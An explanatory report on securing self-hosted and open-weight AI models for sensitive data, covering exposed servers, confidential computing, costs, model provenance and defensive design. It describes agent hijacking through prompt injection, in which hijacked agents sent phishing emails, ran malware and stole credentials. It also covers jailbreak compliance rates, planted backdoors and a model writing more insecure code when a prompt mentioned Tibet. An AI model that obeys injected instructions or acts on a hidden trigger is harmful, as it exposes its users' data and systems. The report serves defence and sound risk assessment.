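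In return, the organisation takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, according to Markovic, that closed models often come with guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often come as files with neither. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks, so an organisation that tests only whether a compressed model still writes good summaries would not notice the weakened protections.

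An organisation that hosts its own model will often have a weaker one as well. The strongest models are closed, and the largest open ones need expensive hardware. SentinelLABS found that the most common models on the self-hosted servers it could see had 8 to 14 billion weights. Of the compressed formats it recorded, 72% stored each weight in only four bits. Such a model may be good enough to summarise a contract, but the organisation should test that on its own documents.

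An organisation that hosts its own model also has to patch the serving software, which can have serious flaws. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed one in Ollama, nicknamed Bleeding Llama. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the flaw let an outsider read parts of the server's memory without logging in, including keys and other users' conversations. Ollama's developers had released a fix on 25 February, ten weeks before the disclosure. Organisations that updated promptly had the fix before most attackers could have known about the flaw, but any that hadn't updated Ollama since installing it were still exposed.

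### Servers open to the internet

The most common mistake that researchers have documented is exposing Ollama to the internet. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting removes this restriction, and its local interface does not require a login. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) explains that anyone who finds such a server can list and use its models, copy them, or add new ones.

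Several groups have counted these servers, with very different results:

| Count | When | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 175,108 (SentinelLABS and Censys) | Over 293 days | Every Ollama server seen at least once |
| 12,269 (LeakIX) | February 2026 | Ollama servers that needed no login |
| More than 25,000 (Insecure Stack) | April 2026 | Ollama servers listed by the search engine Shodan |
| About 300,000 (Cyera) | May 2026 | Estimated Ollama servers reachable from the internet |
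| 7,675 (Rapid7) | November 2026 | Open Ollama servers whose model lists Rapid7 examined |

Much of the variation comes from what each group counted. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) covers only servers without a login, while SentinelLABS counted every server it saw over nearly ten months. More than a third of those servers appeared only once, and some may have been the same machine at a new address. Growth is just as hard to measure. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 servers with a search that had returned 1,139 seven months earlier, but attributes part of the rise to better indexing by the search engine. Other software is exposed too. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a scan that found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which asked for a login at the web level.

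Rapid7 examined the model lists on the 7,675 servers it studied and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). On 1,817, somebody had loaded a model from a bare IP address. A stranger who can add models could in principle replace a vetted one with another of the same name, so the server should check the model's hash at every load, not only at download.

Nearly half of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised that their models could use tools. If such a server is connected to a company's files, an outsider may be able to learn what they contain just by asking the model, without breaking in. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes real attacks on exposed AI systems, in which intruders stole login details and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

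Setting an access key may not be enough to protect a self-hosted model. In November 2026, Chaudary tested vLLM, a model-serving program that many businesses use, with its access key switched on (*Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, 2026). vLLM refused a request without the key at the usual address for prompts but accepted one at a second address. Chaudary closed the gap by putting a separate web server in front of vLLM that passed on only requests to the addresses users needed.

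Internet scans detect only badly protected servers, so they cannot show what share of all self-hosted models is exposed. Many of the servers they find are probably hobby projects, since 56% of those in the SentinelLABS study were on the kind of network that serves homes and small offices. The scans are therefore weak evidence about a company with a competent security team. An organisation without one could easily make a document less safe by moving it from a large cloud provider to its own server.

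### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* is a middle course. The model runs on someone else's machine, but the hardware is meant to keep the machine's owner from reading the data. It works like this:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated environment and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. For large models, the graphics processor needs similar protection.
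2. As the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software in it, called the *measurement*.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report, the *attestation*, containing that number, the measurement and a public key that belongs to the environment.
4. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published software.
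5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the document's key with the environment's public key and sends it. Only the software inside can then decrypt the document.

If $r$ is the random number the customer sent, $m^*$ is the expected measurement, and the report $R$ contains $r_R$ and $m_R$, the customer releases the key only if

$$
\text{Verify}_{\text{chip maker}}(R) = 1, \quad r_R = r \quad \text{and} \quad m_R = m^*.
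$$

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report from a machine that has since changed.

A valid attestation is evidence that particular software started on genuine hardware with the protection switched on. If that software also checks the hash of the weights, the customer can tell which model is running, with much stronger evidence than comparing answers would give. Attestation does not rule out flaws in the software or a backdoor in the weights.

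An incident in November 2026 showed how much a model's security depends on the software that runs it. NEAR AI, which sells confidential access to open models, runs them with a serving program called SGLang. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its servers. The intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. SGLang has to process readable text, so an intruder who controls it can read that text even though the memory encryption hasn't failed. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to SGLang's developers. Since anyone can use SGLang, a self-hosting organisation could have had the same flaw on its own machines.

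Researchers have also attacked the hardware, in some cases inferring secrets from side effects such as how long a calculation takes. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems using inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory. Someone with such a key could sign a convincing report that an unprotected machine is secure. The attack needs physical access, which a cloud provider's own staff may have. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a stolen disk, but less well against a skilled insider at the data centre.

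Large models usually lose little speed, often a few per cent, because most of the time goes on calculations inside the graphics processor. Setting up the checks takes more effort. A customer that never compares the measurement with an expected value is still relying on the provider's word.

### When self-hosting costs less

Self-hosting has a fixed monthly cost for machines and staff, while a hosted model usually charges by the token. If $F$ is the fixed monthly cost, $p$ is the hosted price per million tokens, and $c$ is the organisation's own extra cost per million, mostly electricity, the two options cost the same at a monthly volume of

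$$
V = \frac{F}{p - c}.
$$

The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for self-hosting is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Over three years that comes to about $193 a month. Suppose that a host charges $0.50 per million tokens for the same open-weight model and that electricity costs $0.05 per million. Both of those figures are assumptions, and real prices vary a great deal between models. Then

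$$
V = \frac{193}{0.50 - 0.05} \approx 429 \text{ million tokens a month}.
$$

If the merger agreement and its summary came to 60,000 tokens, the company would have to process about 7,150 such documents a month to break even. That is an average of about 165 tokens a second, day and night. An organisation should check that its machine can handle this rate, because otherwise self-hosting never pays for itself.

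Staff time changes the result more than electricity does. Five hours of maintenance a month at $80 an hour would raise the fixed cost to $593 and the break-even volume to about 1.3 billion tokens. Falling prices also favour the hosted model. If the host halved its price to $0.25, the original break-even volume of 429 million tokens would rise to 965 million, because the saving per million tokens would shrink from $0.45 to $0.20.

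The comparison is fair only if both options run the same model. A small machine can't run anything equivalent to a closed model, which may cost many times more per token, so comparing the two makes self-hosting look misleadingly cheap. An organisation with light or irregular use will seldom save money by self-hosting and needs another reason to do it, such as privacy or working offline. Dragos itself thinks most teams will find self-hosting worthwhile only for their most sensitive work.

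## How organisations decide which model sources to trust with sensitive data

An organisation that runs a model on its own server can decide who handles the data, but it still has to choose whose model to run. The law bars some buyers from using particular models. Other buyers have to weigh the maker's identity and country against price, performance and the harm the model could do in its intended job.

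### What buyers seem to go by

Plenty of data shows which models people use, but very little shows why they trust them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The people Gillin interviewed mostly give cost as the reason, and one considers the strongest models excessive for everyday tasks.

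An earlier survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, produced a very different figure. The firm surveyed about 500 US decision-makers in late 2025 and put open-weight models at 11% of business use, down from 19% a year earlier. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Vercel's is more recent, comes from software developers and counts tokens, so a few heavy users can change it substantially. Neither figure separates work involving sensitive data from other work.

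The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They concluded that low cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that much of the use is hard to track. These reasons match Gillin's, but we can't tell how common they are from three companies picked for an investigation. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, adds privacy and control as reasons, and thinks many adopters leave the risks unaddressed.

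There seems to be no published survey of how much weight buyers give to a model maker's country. One security practitioner, Bassill (2026), has the impression that regulated firms are only starting to ask where a model came from when they buy one, and expects such questions to be standard by 2027.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises staff to confirm that the publisher is credible, look through the account's earlier models, read the full model card and find out which base model the download derives from. It treats an unverified account with no clear history as a warning sign. These checks take minutes and would probably have exposed the fake OpenAI repository described earlier, but they would not reveal a backdoor planted by a credible publisher.

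### Bans and sector rules

The first government bans concerned DeepSeek, whose R1 model became famous in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot that month. In February, Australia barred its products from federal government devices, and South Korea suspended downloads of its app until April. The governments were responding mainly to the app and web service, which send users' data to DeepSeek, unlike a copy of the weights on a buyer's own server.

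American rules have since begun to restrict the models themselves. According to Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 prohibits DeepSeek models on the intelligence agencies' systems. The General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, has also proposed a contract clause that would require all AI to be developed in the US and ban foreign components. The clause was still a draft in March 2026.

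The US Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to the companies on it. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is on the list, but that does not by itself prohibit anyone from running a GLM model they have downloaded.

Most organisations with sensitive data face a different kind of rule:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | What it means for the choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | US hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | In force; privacy rule since 2003 | A company that processes patient records for a hospital must first sign an agreement to protect them |
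| GDPR | Organisations handling personal data in the EU | In force since May 2018 | Outside processors need a contract, and health data gets extra protection |
| DORA | EU banks, insurers and other financial firms | In force since January 2025 | Firms must register technology suppliers and plan how to leave the critical ones |
| CMMC and related defence clauses | US defence contractors | Phasing in since November 2025 | Cloud services that hold controlled defence information must meet a federal security standard |
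| Defence act for 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Law since December 2025 | No DeepSeek models |
| Draft federal AI clause | Suppliers to the US government | Draft in March 2026 | Only AI developed in the US |

The first four rules concern who handles the data and how well they protect it, and don't name any model or country of origin. A US hospital breaks the law if it sends patient letters to an American developer without the agreement HIPAA requires. It needs no such agreement with the maker of a Chinese model that it runs on its own server, because the maker receives no data, but it still has to secure the server.

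### The October 2026 guidance on origin and testing

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on open-weight models. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, presented it as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. Markovic reports that it has five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types of risk. The two companies hold that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and that open weights alone do not make a system dangerous or safe. A buyer should therefore assess a particular use rather than the model in general.

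The central advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a model file came from before testing what it does. Behavioural tests can't confirm that a file is the one its maker released. If somebody altered a model before a bank downloaded it, good test results would be evidence about the altered copy, but the bank could not rely on anyone else's audit of the original. Once a signature has linked the bank's copy to the maker's release, other people's findings about that release apply to the bank's copy too.

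Markovic gives the example of research by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, which showed that small changes to the built-in memory of some newer models can plant a lasting backdoor. A signature check would reveal such a change only if somebody made it after the maker signed the model.

The advice is hard to follow because few makers on Hugging Face seem to sign their models. A buyer will often have to record the missing signature as an open risk and decide what the unsigned model may be used for.

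Both companies also have an interest in the subject, which gave them little reason to conclude that buyers should avoid open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gains from every new model that creates demand for its chips. NVIDIA also bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion, according to Gillin. The advice is still sound, and it fits the aims of the government agencies from five countries behind CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which covers AI systems developed by others.

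### What a maker's country can tell a buyer

Country of origin matters to many buyers because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Buyers can use it to tell which government can put pressure on the maker, which courts could hold the maker to account and, if the maker also hosts the model, where the data may go. They can learn much less from it about where the weights came from.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined Nemotron, a family of open-weight models from the American company NVIDIA. Of the 46 Nemotron models in the paper's larger comparison, 27 started from the weights of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. Another nine started from Meta's Llama, and ten used NVIDIA's own base weights. NVIDIA documents these origins, whereas Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model. But a buyer who looks only at the publisher's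 name will not notice when a model started from another company's weights.

The researchers then tested whether the ancestry was still detectable. They computed a behavioural fingerprint for each of 1,159 models and found the 100 closest matches to each Nemotron model. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue. They accounted for 28.1% of the closest matches to the Nemotron models with Qwen weights, 20.4% for those with NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those with Llama weights. A second method, which compared the weights of a smaller set of models, ranked the three groups in the same order.

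The middle figure may be above the catalogue average because NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues warn that similarity can have other causes, such as shared data or design, and they do not treat it as proof of descent. They also do not test whether any of these models is secure. Their study does show that "no Chinese models" is an ambiguous rule. Microsoft offers Nemotron models in Foundry (Microsoft, 2026), and a customer could choose one specifically to avoid Chinese AI. If the draft federal clause became final with its ban on foreign components, the Nemotron models with Qwen weights would presumably fail it.

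In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's current name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. The advisory is a warning to the companies that own the American models, not evidence that the resulting models are dangerous to their users, though people sometimes cite the two concerns together.

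### How Chinese models did in government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has published the most detailed official evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service. The results are therefore relevant to organisations that would run the weights themselves.

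The most important result for sensitive data is on *agent hijacking*, which means prompt injection against an agent. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, but this matters less to an employer whose staff don't want to misuse the model.

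The US Secretary of Commerce said the evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests don't support a conclusion that broad. They covered only one developer, and a model can be easy to hijack simply because its developer put little effort into training it to resist.

A newer evaluation fits that explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested another Chinese developer's model against 31 publicly available hijacking attacks delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The American models ran with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 ran without any, so the filters may explain part of that gap. The comparison is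 fair for someone choosing between a hosted closed model and an open one without filters, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer's nationality matters.

Evaluation results tend to be cited even after the models they describe have been replaced. In June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) quoted a report stating that "DeepSeek-based agents" are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had published that figure more than eight months earlier. A buyer should check which model version a figure refers to.

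Two other evaluations mainly measure ability. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it found the American frontier about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well Moonshot AI's model can attack software. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. These results are useful to governments, but being worse at cyberattacks does not make a model less trustworthy as an assistant.

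American and European open models have similar weaknesses. Cisco tested eight open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message. Attacks succeeded most often against the French model, Mistral Large 2.

All of these tests measure ordinary weaknesses. None of the results described here shows that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor, and a model with a good hijacking score could still contain one.

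### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike came closer to testing for conditional behaviour in November 2025. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in surrounding text irrelevant to the code, and repeated every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Without any political or other sensitive detail, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. Zentera, a security vendor, summarises the effect as an increase of up to 50%. That figure is a relative increase, so it sounds larger than the absolute increase of about eight flawed programs in every hundred.

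CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that training R1 to follow China's political rules might have taught the model negative associations with certain topics, which then affected unrelated work. R1's behaviour somewhat resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, in which a detail in the prompt also made a model write insecure code. But someone who planted a backdoor would want it to work reliably, and most of R1's programs for Tibet had no severe flaw. With so many variations, a few will look bad by chance, so the pattern across sensitive topics is better evidence than the highest single figure.

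A company writing software for a Tibetan organisation would get worse code from R1 whether or not the flaws were intentional. But it should already be checking all of R1's code, because nearly a fifth of it was flawed even without any sensitive topic. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 did not repeat this test, so it is unclear whether newer Chinese models behave the same way.

### The case for excluding Chinese models, and the case for using them

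The best case for excluding Chinese models is that no test can show that a large model has no hidden behaviour, so a buyer has to rely partly on the developer's honesty. A Chinese developer may have to obey a government with a strong interest in foreign secrets, and a foreign buyer would have little legal recourse. Even a very small chance of sabotage is worth avoiding if the model will write code for a power grid.

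American telephone companies kept buying cheap Chinese network equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this experience and expects AI models to be harder to trace and replace than the equipment was, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

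Supply is another concern. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that both Washington and Beijing signalled in July that they might restrict open-weight models. A downloaded copy would keep working, but the buyer might not be able to get newer versions.

Some of the dangers people raise don't depend on which model an organisation chooses. The House committee describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank that had banned DeepSeek internally would have been just as exposed to these attacks.

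The strongest argument for using a Chinese model is that a buyer who controls the machine it runs on can limit what it does, regardless of who made it. Hugging Face did this after the July break-in. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* recounts that the leading commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' code and commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own systems. For that job, GLM-5.2 was more useful than a hosted American model, and more private because the evidence didn't have to leave the company's systems.

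A better model also makes fewer everyday mistakes, which are certain to occur, whereas sabotage is only a possibility. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites a Stanford analysis that found political censorship often easy to remove, though deeper political biases may remain. Those biases would matter a lot to a foreign ministry but hardly at all to a firm sorting invoices.

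Buyers who want to avoid Chinese models have more options than they did a year ago. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. A hospital or law firm would have to test these models on its own documents, because published coding scores don't reliably show how well a model reads letters or contracts.

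In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. That seems right for an individual organisation. Excluding a Chinese model makes sense if it would have wide powers or if an equally good alternative exists. Excluding it is harder to justify if it would only read one document at a time on an isolated machine and the alternative is a worse model or a host the organisation trusts less.

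### Safeguards that work whoever made the model

An organisation can protect itself without settling which model sources to trust, by designing the system as if the model might misbehave. Zentera distinguishes between the model, which determines behaviour, and the agent, which determines what data and systems that behaviour can affect. A buyer can never fully verify how a model will behave, but it can decide what the agent has access to.

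*Narrow permissions* give the model only the data and tools it needs for the current task. An ordinary program, not the model, should enforce these limits. For example, a program could fetch one document, pass its text to the model and store the answer, so the model never has a password to the archive. An instruction such as "do not open other files" offers much weaker protection, because a backdoored or hijacked model may ignore it. CAISI warns that agents can encounter malicious instructions in emails, websites and code repositories, so narrow permissions are just as necessary for a model from a trusted maker.

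Blocking outbound connections helps stop data from leaving the network. The firewall should refuse every connection from the model's machine except those on a short list. It should also cover look-ups of web addresses, because the addresses can contain data. Data can also leak through the program that displays the model's answers. If it loads images or links automatically, an answer could include a web address containing private details, and the reader's own browser would send them. Displaying answers as plain text prevents this.

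*Review of outputs* catches some harm before anyone acts on it. A program can reject an answer that is too long, contains a web address or mentions a number that isn't in the source. People can judge meaning, but spot checks seldom find rare problems. Suppose one answer in 500 has a serious error and staff check ten answers a day. Over 30 days, the chance that they see even one of the errors is

$$
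1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{300} \approx 45\%.
$$

An error that occurs only in response to a trigger would be even rarer, so spot checks could miss it. Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deletions, therefore need approval every time.

Separating data by sensitivity limits how much one failure can expose. An organisation can use a hosted model to draft public notices, use a model on its own server for contracts, and keep its most sensitive files away from AI. It should also keep each user's or client's documents in a separate session, with no shared memory, so that the model can't reveal one person's data to another.

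These measures do little against a model that gives subtly bad advice, because a model can leave a crucial fact out of a summary without a network connection.

### A hospital choosing a model to summarise letters

Suppose a US hospital receives 300 letters a day from other doctors and wants an AI model to write a half-page summary of each. The model will receive one letter at a time and return text, and it will have no tools. The hospital's cloud provider has already signed the agreement HIPAA requires. The hospital has no staff with experience of running AI models. The numbers here are invented.

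The hospital first rules out, on legal grounds, any service whose operator has not signed such an agreement. This excludes consumer chatbots, whether American or Chinese. The remaining options are models that the cloud provider runs under its agreement and open-weight models that the hospital runs on its own machines.

Next, the hospital should test the remaining models on its own work. Doctors could compare summaries of 300 old letters with the originals, looking for serious omissions such as a missing allergy. Even if they found none, the true rate of serious omissions could be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which would mean three bad summaries a day. The hospital should therefore always show the original letter beside the summary and, where it can, take allergies and medicines directly from the patient record.

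The hospital would not save money by running its own server. At 2,000 tokens per letter, it would process about 18 million tokens a month, far below the break-even volume of 429 million in the earlier example. It would also have to maintain a machine full of medical records without experienced staff, and might have nobody to share the liability. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) cautions that self-hosted open models may come without the legal protection that some hosted services offer against harmful or inaccurate output.

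With these facts, the hospital should choose whichever model does best in its test from those its cloud provider runs under the signed agreement, with the strictest retention setting. Other facts would lead to a different choice:

| If instead | The hospital should |
|---|---|
| Its rules forbid sending letters to any outside company | Run an open-weight model on an isolated server, and hire or train someone to maintain it |
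| A Chinese and a Western open model do equally well in that setting | Choose the Western one, which costs it nothing and avoids trouble with future bans |
| A government contract forbids foreign AI components | Check the base model's origin as well as the publisher's |
| The model will also book appointments or edit records | Give most weight to resistance to hijacking, and have a person approve each action |
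| Doctors will rely on the summary without opening the letter | Postpone the project until much larger tests show a very low rate of omissions |

The hardest case is a Chinese model that would run on an isolated server and is clearly better than the alternatives. Suppose it omits something serious from 0.5% of summaries, compared with 1.5% for the best Western model. Over about 110,000 summaries a year, the Chinese model would make about 1,100 fewer serious omissions. Without tools or a network connection, a backdoor in it could do little except corrupt summaries. It would have to corrupt about 1,100 a year to cancel out that advantage, and somebody would probably notice corruption on that scale.

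That reasoning works for ordinary patients, whom a foreign government has no reason to single out. It would be weaker at a military hospital, where a backdoor could exist solely to alter one officer's summary. It would also fail if the hospital later connected the same model to its email, because a single hidden instruction could then expose far more than one letter.
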